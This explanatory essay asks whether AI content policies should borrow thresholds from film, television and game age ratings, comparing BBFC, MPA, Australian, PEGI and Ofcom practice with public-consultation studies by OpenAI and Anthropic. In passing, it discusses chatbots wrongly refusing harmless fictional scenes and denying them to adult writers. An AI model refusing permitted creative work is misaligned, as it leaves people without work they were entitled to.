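# Should AI content policies be calibrated against established media rating systems?

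## What age ratings and AI content policies each decide

An age rating is a public label showing which age group a finished work suits. Examples are PG-13 for an American film, 15 for a British film and R 18+ for an Australian video game. Rating boards, which may be private, public or appointed by an industry, assign these labels using published criteria for violence, sex, nudity, drugs and language.

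Companies that build AI systems face a decision that looks similar. A chatbot can write a torture scene or draw a nude, so its developer has to decide in advance what it may produce, for whom and in what circumstances. The developer's written rules on this are its content policy, and a refusal is when the model declines all or part of a user's request. One proposal is to borrow from the rating boards, which have far more practice at sorting violent and sexual material. Whether that makes sense depends on what a rating decides.

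### Who assigns age ratings

In the United States, a board of parents rates films. The board belongs to the Classification and Rating Administration, a voluntary scheme set up by the National Association of Theatre Owners and the Motion Picture Association (MPA), the big studios' trade body. The MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require every board member to be a parent with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and ordinary raters to have a child between five and fifteen when they join. They watch the completed film, fill in preliminary ballots, discuss it and agree on the rating they believe most American parents would choose. MPA members must submit their films, but anyone else may turn the rating down and release the film without one.

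The rating criteria combine judgement with counting. A PG-13 film may contain violence, but generally not violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent. One use of one of the harsher sexual swear words requires at least a PG-13, and a second requires an R unless two thirds of the raters vote that most parents would accept a PG-13.

American television has no comparable board. According to the TV Parental Guidelines' *Frequently Asked Questions*, networks or producers rate each episode of their own programmes, and a Monitoring Board takes complaints. News and sport carry no rating. Parents can set the V-chip, a device inside the television, to block everything at or above a chosen rating. Control of the scheme is currently disputed. Winslow (2026) reported in *House Dems ‘Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to ‘Censor’ Transgender Content* that 68 members of Congress told the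 US communications regulator that it has no authority to prescribe guidelines for TV ratings.

The British film industry founded the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) in 1912, after local authorities had begun to impose their own, widely varying standards, according to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The board is independent of both industry and government, and its compliance officers do the rating. The force of a BBFC label depends on where people watch. Local councils license cinemas and can overrule the BBFC on any film shown in their area, though they have generally accepted its decisions since the 1920s. A 1984 act of Parliament covers discs and tapes. The arrangement for streaming services is voluntary, according to the BBFC's *What We Do*. The board revises its criteria every four to five years after consulting the public.

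Australia's labels have the most legal force. Films and games generally need a classification before anyone may supply them, and each label corresponds to a degree of "impact", from very mild (G) through moderate (M) and strong (MA 15+) to high (R 18+). G, PG and M are advisory, but the law limits who may buy or watch anything rated MA 15+ or higher. Works beyond the top of the scale are Refused Classification, and nobody may sell, hire, advertise or import them. Most publications, however, need no classification, according to Australian Classification's *What are the ratings?*, so an ordinary novel is sold without a label.

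The government-appointed Classification Board sets the Australian standard but now does very little of the labelling. In its 2024–25 annual report, the Board counted 829 decisions of its own and 404,831 by industry, of which 394,619 came from a single questionnaire for online and mobile games. The government has approved that questionnaire and three other tools, which are run by Netflix, Amazon and the ratings company Spherex. The law treats the tools' output as the Board's own decisions, which the Board can revoke and replace. A tool may be a questionnaire or a computer program, and according to Australian Classification's *Industry classifications*, either a person or an AI may use it.

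The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), an alliance of rating bodies, uses a questionnaire to rate games and apps. A developer answers questions about the product, and software turns the answers into a label for each region. IARC says its system has rated more than 19 million games and apps, which is more than any panel of viewers could handle.

Human raters still review boxed games. In North America, at least three trained raters from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry founded in 1994, agree on a label. Under Europe's PEGI system, a Dutch institute checks games in the 3 and 7 categories, and the UK's Games Rating Authority checks those in the 12, 16 and 18 categories. Violence that looks as it would in real life meets the threshold for a 16, and gross violence or apparently motiveless killing brings an 18, according to PEGI's *What do the labels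 mean?*.

Apple has its own questionnaire for the App Store. Developers report how often each kind of content occurs, and Apple generates the label.

| System | Who assigns the label | Labels, mildest first |
|---|---|---|
| US film | Board of parents | G; PG; PG-13 (strong caution for under-13s); R (under-17s need an adult); NC-17 (nobody 17 or under) |
| US television | Networks and producers | TV-Y; TV-Y7; TV-G; TV-PG; TV-14; TV-MA |
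| UK film and video | BBFC | U; PG; 12A in cinemas (under-12s need an adult) or 12 on disc; 15; 18; R18 (explicit sex, licensed premises only) |
| Australian film and games | Classification Board, approved tools, accredited classifiers | G; PG; M (not recommended under 15); MA 15+ (under-15s need an adult); R 18+; X 18+ (explicit sex, films only); Refused Classification |
| North American games | ESRB, or IARC questionnaire | E; E10+; T (13); M (17); AO (18) |
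| European games | PEGI, or IARC questionnaire | 3; 7; 12; 16; 18 |
| App Store | Apple, from the developer's answers | 4+; 9+; 13+; 16+; 18+ |

### Where an AI content policy takes effect

A content policy operates in three places, which do not always agree with one another.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public rulebook for model behaviour as a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override a hard rule, but they can override a default by asking for something else. For example, the model normally avoids abusing people but will generally insult a user who asks for a roasting. Further principles add safeguards for users under 18.

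Developers then train their models to follow the written policy, but the training is imperfect. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach something that contradicts them, and it can never cover every situation that users will produce. A model that refuses a harmless scene may therefore be breaking its developer's policy.

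A moderation classifier is a program, separate from the model, that scores text or images for categories such as violence or sexual content and flags whatever scores above a set threshold. It can block a request before the model answers, or remove an answer the model has produced. OpenAI's rulebook does not cover this software, because it describes the model and "not the entire product", which also includes monitoring and policy enforcement.

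A novelist whose scene is blocked can't easily tell whether the cause was a written rule, a quirk of the model's training or a classifier with a low threshold. These separate layers also complicate anchoring, which means setting a policy's thresholds by reference to an outside standard such as an age rating. Writing "PG-13" into the rules does not change the classifier, and it changes the model only if the developer then trains the model on them.

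### Limiting an audience and stopping a work

A rating board receives a finished work and decides whom to warn about it or, in some systems, whom to keep out. Under the American rules, the board does not determine what filmmakers may put in their films, and adults can still buy a ticket to a film rated NC-17. When an AI model refuses to write a scene, there is no work from that model to rate or restrict. A mistaken refusal therefore denies the scene even to an adult writer, whereas a film rated too high loses its teenage viewers.

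Some ratings do more than label finished work. Australia's Refused Classification category works as a ban on supply. Ratings can also influence production. A games publisher unhappy with a label can revise the game and resubmit it, and an American film producer may ask the board's chair for informal advice on a script or a single scene before the film is complete. The publisher or producer still decides what to cut, knowing which label each version would earn.

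Under rating systems, the board also judges only the content, and somebody else, usually a cinema or a shop, checks the customer's age. A chatbot has no such intermediary. OpenAI observes that the assistant can rely only on what it can see in the conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation. A developer who adopts a label such as 15 therefore also needs age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age, from self-declaration to identity checks.

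Film raters judge a whole film, while a model may be given only a single page of a novel. Video games are closer to chatbots, because players influence what happens in them. According to the ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, raters do not play games through before rating them, partly because it would take too long and partly because players' choices can lead to so many different events. They rely on what the publisher discloses, and test some games after release. For apps such as YouTube, whose content isn't fixed in advance, PEGI has a label that recommends parental guidance and shows an exclamation mark instead of an age.

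Some rating schemes have begun to cover AI assistants, chatbots and interactive features. Apple tells developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they report how often sensitive content appears, and it rates apps 18+ if they have a virtual companion that engages the user in sexual or romantic exchanges. Better Internet for Kids (2026) reported that since June 2026 PEGI has also asked about features such as chat and paid random items, which can raise a game's age label. These labels apply to the whole product. They help a parent decide whether a child should have the app, but they don't specify what the app should write once the child has it.

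### Three things "calibration" can mean

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which two men draw guns in a crowded bar. Calibrating the model's policy against age ratings could mean any of three things, some of which commit the developer to much more than others.

The developer might adopt a rating as the rule. Meta did this for teenagers in 2025, when it announced that its AI should avoid responses that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Meta hitches Teen Account content settings to MPA’s PG-13 rating*). Under such a rule the model can write the quarrel, the shots and a man dying on the floor, but should leave out lingering, lifelike detail about his wounds. For an adult novelist, the developer would presumably use an R or 18 rating, which would allow nearly all of the fight. The developer no longer has to define the limit itself, but has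 to guess how a board that rates whole films would judge one page of prose.

A second approach keeps the developer's own severity scale and maps each level to a rating. Shots heard from the street might correspond to PG, a visible wound to 12A, a detailed one to 15 and prolonged suffering to 18. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* contains a working map of this kind. Infrequent realistic violence, such as a shoot-out, makes an app 13+, and frequent realistic violence makes it 18+. Apple does not allow apps with prolonged graphic or sadistic violence in the App Store.

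Apple's map is hard to apply to a novel when a model is given only one page. A gunfight counts as infrequent if it is the only one in a family saga, but as frequent if it appears in a thriller with a gunfight in every chapter, and the page alone doesn't show which book it belongs to. Apple's age rating for infrequent realistic violence also varies by country, from 12 in Brazil and South Korea to 13 in most of the world and 16 in Vietnam, so a developer who maps severity onto ages has to choose a country or keep several maps.

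Calibration in the third sense doesn't change the policy and uses rated works only as an outside test. An evaluator could take bar shoot-outs from films that the BBFC passed at 12A, 15 and 18, ask the model for prose scenes of matching strength and record what it refuses. By the BBFC's standard, the model is too restrictive if it refuses to write for an adult what a 15-year-old may watch in a cinema, and too permissive if it gives a thirteen-year-old the 18-rated version. In either case the developer has to explain the gap, and may have a good reason for it. Most novels have no rating, so the test has to apply judgements about pictures and sound to text.

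The three approaches also respond differently when a board changes its standards. *Changing with the times*, by the BBFC's chief executive (Austin, 2024), describes a slightly stricter line on borderline violent scenes that are notably bloody, sadistic or distressing, which the board adopted after consulting the public. A model whose rule was "nothing above a 15" would have had to become stricter too. A developer with a map would have had to redraw one boundary or knowingly leave it out of date. If ratings were an outside test, the model could have kept writing the same shoot-out, and only its score would have changed.

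## How rating boards and AI developers find out what the public accepts

The BBFC took a stricter line on borderline violence after a process of about fifteen months in which it asked thousands of people what they thought of films it had already rated. AI developers have started to run similar consultations, but they ask participants different questions.

### The BBFC's 2023 consultation

In December 2022 the BBFC appointed We Are Family, a research and marketing agency specialising in children and families, to carry out the work. In March 2023 the BBFC's own compliance managers were drafting questions for each subject area and choosing the clips participants would see, according to the minutes of that month's board meeting. At that meeting, two months before the first focus groups, the board also discussed how to publicise the new guidelines and show audiences that its decisions were based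 on public opinion.

Discussions came before the survey. Some people joined focus groups, others watched films at cinema screenings, and teenagers watched with their friends at what the agency called film parties. For sexual violence and abuse, the agency set up an online community where people could talk more openly and in more detail. The BBFC noted that this stage was nearly over by July 2023. The board heard the findings in September, shortly before the survey began.

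The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* gives the total of 12,000 participants. Most of them filled in a questionnaire. The Market Research Society, a British professional body, put the number surveyed at over 11,000 in *BBFC's 2024 guidelines research*, its advertisement for a talk by the agency's chief executive. That leaves fewer than 1,000 people who took part only in the groups, screenings and online discussions.

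Across all the stages, participants saw 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. Austin explains that the BBFC was most interested in borderline cases, such as a scene that could be a 15 or an 18, and wanted to know which rating people would choose and why. This focus is sensible because a scene that everyone would rate 15 does not help the board decide where to draw the line between 15 and 18.

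The BBFC's *Classification Guidelines Public Consultation 2019* (2019) describes the previous round and shows more clearly how much thought such answers involve. Members of 32 focus groups each watched three or four films beforehand, then took part in a two-hour discussion that included clips chosen by the BBFC. In the survey that followed, interviewers spoke to film viewers at home for 15 to 20 minutes, while a sample of the general public completed a six-minute questionnaire. The interviewers showed the film viewers a list of 62 recent titles and asked whether they agreed with the rating of each one they had seen. Anyone who disagreed then said whether the rating was too high or too low.

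The 15 rating caused the most disagreement in that round. Adults who objected mostly thought the films should have been rated higher, while teenagers complained that the board was too strict. The BBFC also surveyed visitors to its website, many of them film professionals and enthusiasts, and analysed their answers separately because such visitors had sometimes disagreed with the wider public in the past. The board's findings about what the public accepts therefore depend partly on whom it counts as the public. The BBFC considers parents' views the most relevant because parents rely most on the labels.

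After the 2023 survey, the BBFC drafted the new guidelines itself. Its classifiers reviewed the proposed revisions on 24 January 2024, according to the BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024). The board published the guidelines on 19 March, and they came into force on 1 May.

### What changed in the British guidelines

Participants broadly supported the existing approach to violence but tended to want the higher rating when a scene was borderline. The BBFC responded that intense or impactful violence might now need a higher rating at any level of the scale. The Press and Journal reported that some participants thought two James Bond films from the 1960s should be rated higher.

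Suicide and self-harm rose to second place among people's worries, behind sexual violence and ahead of sex, other violence and drugs. The BBFC barely changed its rules on them because participants were largely content with how it already handled these subjects. They wanted warnings, and the BBFC said it would keep highlighting such material in the content advice that accompanies a rating. A developer reading only the list of worries might have concluded that the public wanted tighter limits on fiction about suicide.

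Participants disliked the length, nudity and sexual detail of some sex scenes that the board had passed at 12A, and similar scenes are now more likely to get a 15. Austin adds that sex which appears rough or aggressive also counts towards the higher rating. At the border between 15 and 18, though, people were happy for the board to be more lenient about some sexual references, especially in comedy.

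The board also relaxed its treatment of some drug use. People had become slightly more accepting of cannabis at 12A, provided that the film did not glamorise it or show it often or in detail. They considered the rules on solvent misuse too cautious, and the BBFC loosened them after consulting experts. Its standards for other drugs did not change.

Parents worried that children would repeat words such as "bitch" and "dick", and certain words that the board used to allow at PG now require a 12A. The board relaxed its rules for trailers, and a trailer rated 12A may now include an isolated use of strong language.

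Austin calls the changes "relatively minimal". An AI developer whose policy followed the 2019 guidelines would have had to adjust perhaps half a dozen boundaries, tightening some and loosening others. A single "strictness" setting could not have made these changes, because the public wanted more caution about violence and less about cannabis.

### How far the BBFC's figures can be trusted

In the BBFC's survey, 99% of respondents recognised at least one of its symbols, 78% recognised them all, and 97% saw a benefit in age ratings for at least some audiences. Among parents and caregivers, 90% said they trusted BBFC ratings all or most of the time, as did 91% of teachers and 88% of people aged 16 to 19. When asked about agreement, 87% of parents and caregivers said they agreed with the ratings all or most of the time.

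The BBFC published these figures about itself, from research it commissioned and helped to design. It can also use them to argue that streaming services should carry its labels, which it wants them to do. The same press release reported that 81% of people want one consistent system across cinema, discs and streaming. In October 2025 the BBFC released another survey, of 2,000 parents who subscribe to streaming services. Advanced Television's *Survey* (2025) reported that 73% of them trusted BBFC ratings more than any alternative.

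None of this makes the numbers wrong, but it is easy to say you trust a familiar symbol, so such answers are weak evidence that the board put the border between 12A and 15 in the right place. The 2018 interviews included a harder test, in which people judged particular films they had seen, and 92% of film viewers agreed with the ratings. That figure and the later 87% came from different questions, so they don't show that agreement has fallen.

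The critic David Flint attacked the whole exercise in *The BBFC Doesn't Know What It Is Doing* (Desperate Living, 2024). He complained, among other things, that the board had published only a press release, so outsiders could not check for leading questions. According to Austin, the full research report was online by June. A reader who claimed to have taken the survey commented under Flint's article that one question about violence had offered no way to say there wasn't too much. This recollection is unverified, but it shows why the wording of questionnaires matters. The BBFC's 2019 report included its questionnaires as an appendix.

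Flint also objects in principle, arguing that public opinion changes with whatever the press happens to be blaming and that a board that boasts of its expertise should not follow it. The board's handling of solvents partly answers this, since it took the public's view to experts before acting. But the objection also confuses what is harmful with what people find acceptable, and a consultation is good evidence only of what they find acceptable. Experts may know whether a scene is likely to harm a twelve-year-old, but they have no special knowledge of whether parents would be annoyed to come across it in a 12A film, so the board has little choice but to ask parents.

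### Raters who stand in for the public

The American film board relies on its own raters, who are parents, to predict what other parents would choose. Compared with a consultation held every few years, this has the practical advantage that raters judge whole films and can respond at once if attitudes shift. But a handful of parents may predict badly, and only a separate survey of other parents could show whether they do.

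Australia's Classification Act of 1995 requires decisions to take into account the "standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults", along with the work's literary, artistic or educational merit, its general character and its intended audience. The official guidelines describe a reasonable adult as someone with common sense and an open mind, who can balance personal opinion against generally accepted community standards. The Classification Board can refuse to classify a work that offends the standards of reasonable adults badly enough.

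A reasonable adult in this sense is not the same as the average poll respondent. In 2007, the company Adultshop.com challenged an X 18+ label on a sexually explicit film, relying on survey evidence that most adults were not offended by such material. The Federal Court left the judgement with the Classification Review Board, which had set the label on appeal, so survey results can inform the decision without settling it.

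Australian law requires the Board to consider the standards of reasonable adults, and a distributor has grounds to go to court if the Board ignores them. The law doesn't require anyone to ask the public about a particular film, but it does say that whoever appoints Board members should consider how desirable it is for the Board to broadly represent the Australian community. For the many games rated by questionnaire, the reasonable adult's standards matter only when someone writes or approves the questions, or when the Board overrules a result.

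### Ofcom's research on offensive language

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, asks the public about individual words. The research company Ipsos carried out Ofcom's latest study, *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026). Earlier editions appeared in 2010, 2016 and 2021.

For the new edition, 4,289 adults took an online survey in March 2026. According to Ofcom, it covered 183 potentially offensive words and phrases, and at least 1,000 people judged each one. They said how acceptable it would be on television before and after the 9pm watershed, the time before which British broadcasters should not generally show material unsuitable for children. Ofcom then gave each term separate ratings for the two periods, which it had not done before. Ipsos also held 24 online focus groups and 10 in-depth interviews to find out why people answered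 as they did.

The 2021 edition was much smaller. Its 368 survey respondents assessed 186 words over five days, according to Ipsos' *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio*. A survey with 1,000 answers for each term has a sampling margin of error of roughly three percentage points, if the sample behaves like a random one. Few other parts of a content policy could be based on evidence that precise.

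Participants found swearing more acceptable than discriminatory language because swearing does not target a group, whereas some racial terms struck them as harmful at any hour. They also felt that British society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discrimination. They were more relaxed about on-demand services, where viewers choose what to watch. They rarely judged a word without considering who was saying it and why.

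The impression that society is becoming more relaxed about swearing is untested and may not hold elsewhere. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) tests words in a similar way, and its survey in late 2025 put 31 words into 12 broadcast scenarios, from radio talkback to late-evening drama. The BSA's *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026) reports that tolerance of strong language had dipped over four years, partly reversing a long softening of attitudes. A developer that had loosened its rules because it expected attitudes to keep softening would have been wrong about New Zealand.

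Ofcom's research helps the regulator and broadcasters interpret existing rules, but Ofcom does not treat it as a set of instructions. In its *Note to Broadcasters* (2021), Ofcom said that the new findings would not fundamentally change how it applied its rules on offensive language.

This work is attractive to companies that make text models because a swear word is the same word in a novel as in a television script, so they don't have to translate judgements about pictures into judgements about prose. But a novelist who requests foul-mouthed dialogue has chosen it, while viewers may hear a broadcast insult without having asked for it. Judging by what participants said about on-demand services, people would probably accept more in the novelist's case, although nobody in Ofcom's survey rated the words in that setting.

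### OpenAI's 2025 study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company looked for places where people disagreed with its rulebook, the Model Spec. The study included about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, but they could write their reasons in their native language.

Participants judged answers to prompts rather than the rulebook itself. OpenAI picked prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about how a model should behave, and prepared four answers to each. Three were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions about the best response, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models. Each person worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranking the four answers by their own preference and explaining the ranking. They also scored a list of criteria for judging the answers and added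 their own.

To compare those preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec's written rules. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time.

If the 80% figure counts pairs of answers that the person and the model put in the same order, it is well above chance but leaves room for a disagreement on almost every prompt. Four answers make six pairs. Two random rankings would agree on three of the six on average, while 80% agreement is nearly five.

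It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the rules. OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and concedes that this probably affects how the model interprets the Spec. Where a rule is vague, the model may rely on what it learned from that data, and so agree with the participants even if the rule gave it little guidance. Repeating the test without the rules, or with deliberately altered rules, would show how much difference the text makes.

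For age ratings, where people and the ranker disagreed matters more than the average. They agreed most on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Film boards spend much of their time on sexual and graphic material, one of the areas where OpenAI's rules had the least support from the people it asked.

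OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the first, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported, opposed or were unrelated to each change. In the second, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording and tested whether the ranker agreed with people more often under that wording. The automated method could handle far more responses, but it missed some of what people meant. In one conversation, the researcher worked out that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not.

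OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility, and they were less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules. They considered risks that participants could not see in a single exchange, such as large-scale political manipulation. The company did not show participants the final wording, so it is not known whether they would have recognised it as what they had asked for.

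In February 2025 OpenAI mentioned earlier pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. It describes the August study as a first iteration of the complete process, from collecting opinions to changing the rulebook.

OpenAI later built a dataset called CoVal from the criteria that participants had scored and written. One version keeps the full range of criteria for each prompt, including contradictory ones, and another reduces them to a short list of compatible ones. Criteria are more useful than rankings for setting a threshold. If people prefer the second of four fight scenes, the developer still has to guess whether they liked the restraint or the dialogue. With a highly scored criterion such as "describes the injury without dwelling on it", the developer would know why. The short list is easier to train on, but it leaves out contradictions that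 may show where people would set the threshold differently.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an earlier experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They invited about 1,000 American adults to help draft a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. On an online platform called Polis, participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

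Researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across the different groups of voters and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The team then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, including age, disability and religion.

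The experiment showed that a developer can train a working model on rules from members of the public, but it had a small effect on Anthropic's product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research, but it did not replace its own constitution with the public's.

A vote on general principles also does little to settle whether a particular scene is acceptable. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should not encourage violence, but they may disagree about whether a novelist's description of a stabbing does so. The BBFC avoids this problem by showing people specific scenes.

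### What each method can justify

| Method | Whose views | What they judge | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBFC consultation | 12,000 people in the UK, mostly by survey | Whole films, trailers and clips | BBFC | Every four to five years |
| Ofcom language research | 4,289 UK adults, plus groups and interviews | 183 words and phrases, before and after 9pm | Ofcom | 2010, 2016, 2021, 2026 |
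| US film board | The raters, who are all parents | Each finished film | The raters | Every film |
| Australian Board | Its members, applying the "reasonable adults" test | Each work that comes to the Board | Its members | Every decision |
| OpenAI study | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers to each prompt | OpenAI | Pilots, then a full study in 2025 |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | One-sentence rules | Anthropic | 2023 |

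OpenAI's sample is the only international one, which suits a product that people use all over the world. But a third of participants were in the United States, and the other 18 countries had about 37 people each on average, too few to tell how much graphic violence Kenyan or Japanese adults would accept. An average across all 19 countries could easily be a standard that no single country holds. The BBFC can speak with some confidence about British families, but its consultation gives it no authority to speak for anyone else.

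The AI developers have an advantage in the material they show participants. People use chatbots through short exchanges, so OpenAI's participants judged something close to ordinary use. The BBFC's focus groups and screenings gave people hours with the material, but most of its 12,000 participants only took the survey, so the difference in time for reflection is smaller than those sessions suggest. OpenAI's participants had to explain each ranking in writing, though they did so alone and never heard anyone disagree with them.

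The more serious difference is that the BBFC asked people which age group borderline scenes suited, while OpenAI asked people which answer they preferred. Someone may rank a gory answer last because they dislike gore, and still believe that any adult who wants it should be able to have it. Such preferences are a reasonable basis for a model's default behaviour when users haven't said what they want, but a poor basis for refusing an explicit request. OpenAI acknowledges the related problem that participants could judge erotica without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance on the model.

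A consultation's authority also depends on who decides what to do with the results. None of these organisations treats the public's answer as binding. But the BBFC does not make the films it rates, and in Australia a distributor can challenge the decision in court. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, consulted the public about their own products and then chose which results to accept. OpenAI itself worries that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts hard to interpret.

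A developer that adopts the BBFC's limit at 15 for teenage users in Britain can therefore cite public support, at least for filmed scenes. That support does not extend to prose, to teenagers in Brazil or to refusing an adult's request. To cover those cases, a developer would have to ask people the BBFC's question about its own material. It would show them the same written scene at several strengths and ask how old a user should be to get each version, and whether the model should refuse to write any version for an adult.

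## How rating boards weigh context

A stabbing can get a film rated 18, or it can be allowed at PG if the victim cries out and runs away. Rating boards publish the criteria they use to distinguish such scenes. These criteria overlap considerably, but some require far more judgement from the rater than others.

### Violence at the BBFC

The BBFC considers a film's context (including its setting and purpose), its theme or subject matter, and its tone and impact, meaning how it is likely to make its audience feel. The board has separate standards for issues such as language, drugs, sex and violence.

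The BBFC sets out its current standards for violence in a short guide with worked examples. At U, violence must be very mild and justified in some way, such as by being comic or animated. PG allows mild violence and a brief sight of blood. At 12A, violence can be moderate if it doesn't dwell on detail, and at 15 it can be strong if there is no sustained focus on pain or suffering. At 18, the board generally lets adults choose for themselves unless the material risks real harm, for instance by showing a dangerous act in detail.

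Features that count against a scene at any level include techniques that are easy to copy, glamorised knives, and abuse in a home or school, where children should feel safe. Injuries from a medical procedure may get a lower rating than the same injuries from a fight. Spoken descriptions of violence also count, and more detailed and disturbing descriptions are likely to get a higher rating. This point about descriptions is probably the most useful one in the guide for a company whose model writes prose.

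In the family film *Wonka*, a policeman holds the hero's head underwater in a fountain and then hits him with a truncheon. The policeman is inept and apologetic, the hero waits politely for the blow, and the film cuts away before it lands. The BBFC decided that the comedy made the scene much milder. But holding someone's head underwater is dangerous, and the scene was too detailed for a U, so the film got a PG.

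Humour has less predictable effects on stronger material. *The Suicide Squad* contains stabbings, beheadings and bodies torn apart, yet the BBFC passed it at 15 because the anarchic comedy and imaginary creatures distance the violence from reality. People who watched the film for the board's consultation agreed. *Once Upon a Time... in Hollywood* is also bloody and darkly funny, but it got an 18. One of its heroes slams a woman's head into walls and furniture until much of her face caves in, and the BBFC judged this too brutal for a 15 "despite the outrageous humour". The two decisions are compatible, since the first film's violence is fantastical and theScene in the second dwells on a single victim, but a producer who knew only that comedy softens violence could easily have guessed the second rating wrong.

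### Australia's ladder of impact

The Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012* list six "classifiable elements": themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. The Classification Board assesses the impact of each element, and of all of them together, on a scale from very mild (G) through mild (PG) to high (R 18+). A film with very high impact is Refused Classification.

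Close-ups, slow motion, realism, length and repetition can all raise the impact of a scene. So can interactivity, which matters mostly for games. Impact may be lower if something is mentioned rather than shown, or shown only in passing.

Context determines whether the story justifies the content, and it matters most at the lowest ratings. At G and PG, context must justify all six elements. At R 18+, it must justify only implied sexual violence, and there are almost no limits on themes or language. This makes sense because a violent moment in a children's film is excused mainly because the story needs it, and a film for adults doesn't need an excuse.

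A few limits apply regardless of context. G and PG films may not contain sexual violence. Sex at R 18+ may look realistic, but the general rule is "simulation, yes – the real thing, no". A film that gives detailed instruction in crime or illegal drug use is Refused Classification, even if it contains no gore.

### The American swear-word rule

American raters rely most on counting when they assess the harsher sexual swear words, chiefly "fuck". A second use normally raises a film's rating from PG-13 to R, and under the Motion Picture Association's rules so does a single use in a sexual sense. Raters can override either result by a two-thirds vote if the context or the way a character says the word would make it acceptable to most parents, or if the word is hardly noticeable.

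The Motion Picture Association's *Ratings Guide* for parents gives a better idea of the exception's limits. A PG-13 film may contain one use and, "although not the norm", possibly one or two more. A screenwriter who includes ten should therefore expect an R.

Deseret News (2025) reported in November that the association, which had previously disclosed little about how raters assess films, had just put the guide online without much publicity. The guide is detailed enough to distinguish "strong bloody violence", in which much of the violence is both brutal and bloody, from "strong/bloody violence", in which some is brutal and some is bloody, but much of it is not both.

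Two other American rules are fairly firm. Any drug use initially means at least a PG-13, and a film's theme alone cannot take it above PG-13. With suicide, for example, the rating depends on how much the film shows. A brief mention can pass at PG, a heavily implied suicide with a non-graphic aftermath can be PG-13, and showing the act may take the film to an R.

### Ofcom's rules for broadcasters

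British broadcasters have to consider who is likely to be watching, as well as what they show. Ofcom's *Section one* (2021), the part of its Broadcasting Code that protects under-18s, applies the watershed restrictions from 5.30am to 9pm and counts anyone under 15 as a child. The shift to more adult material at 9pm must not be too abrupt, and the strongest programmes should come later in the evening.

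Some of these rules are absolute. Before the watershed, television channels must not broadcast the most offensive language, however good the reason, or show a film that the BBFC has rated 18 unless viewers need a PIN to watch it. Other rules require judgement. Channels can broadcast milder offensive language before the watershed if the context justifies it, and violence must be both "appropriately limited" and justified by context.

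Ofcom's *Section two* (2021) lists what context includes:

- the editorial content of the programme or series
- the channel or service
- the time of broadcast
- the programmes before and after it
- how much harm or offence that sort of material is likely to cause
- the likely size, make-up and expectations of the audience
- whether viewers can find out in advance what they are about to see
- the effect on people who come across the material unawares

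The list is explicitly incomplete. Most of it concerns the circumstances of the broadcast, which the BBFC cannot know when it rates a film.

An Ofcom decision from January 2013 shows how much those circumstances can matter. Channel 4 had shown *X-Men Origins: Wolverine*, a superhero film rated 12A by the BBFC, at 6.55pm on a Sunday. The channel had made 27 edits to remove close-ups and tone down the stabbings, and it argued that the fights were obviously fantasy because the characters' wounds healed at once. Ofcom still found a breach. Stabbings recurred throughout the film, and Ofcom thought one three-minute scene of hot needles drilling into the hero's head was close to torture. About 115,000 of the 969,000 viewers were aged four to fifteen, including 46,000 under ten. Ofcom didn't think parents would have expected anything so intense at that hour.

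An edited 12A film was therefore still too strong for that audience. An AI developer that applied the 12A standard to a product popular with young children could make the same mistake.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

None of these systems relies entirely on rules or entirely on judgement, but they can be roughly ordered by how much they rely on each. The software tools approved by the Australian government rely most on rules. According to Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided*, they work by "logic rules and algorithms", although somebody still has to judge the content to answer questions about it. The American board comes next because it has a word count, which raters can vote to set aside. The BBFC is near the middle because it describes each level in some detail and publishes worked examples.

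Australia's Classification Board has more freedom. At MA 15+, its only standards for non-sexual violence are that the context should justify it and the impact should be no higher than "strong". Ofcom is hard to place because its ban on the strongest language before 9pm is absolute, while its general test for offensive material is the most open-ended of all.

Fixed rules let people plan. For example, a producer can count the swear words in a script before hiring actors. But counting doesn't distinguish a word muttered in terror from one screamed at a child, which is presumably why the American board lets its raters override the count. Because they can, a producer can't be sure what rating a script with two uses will get.

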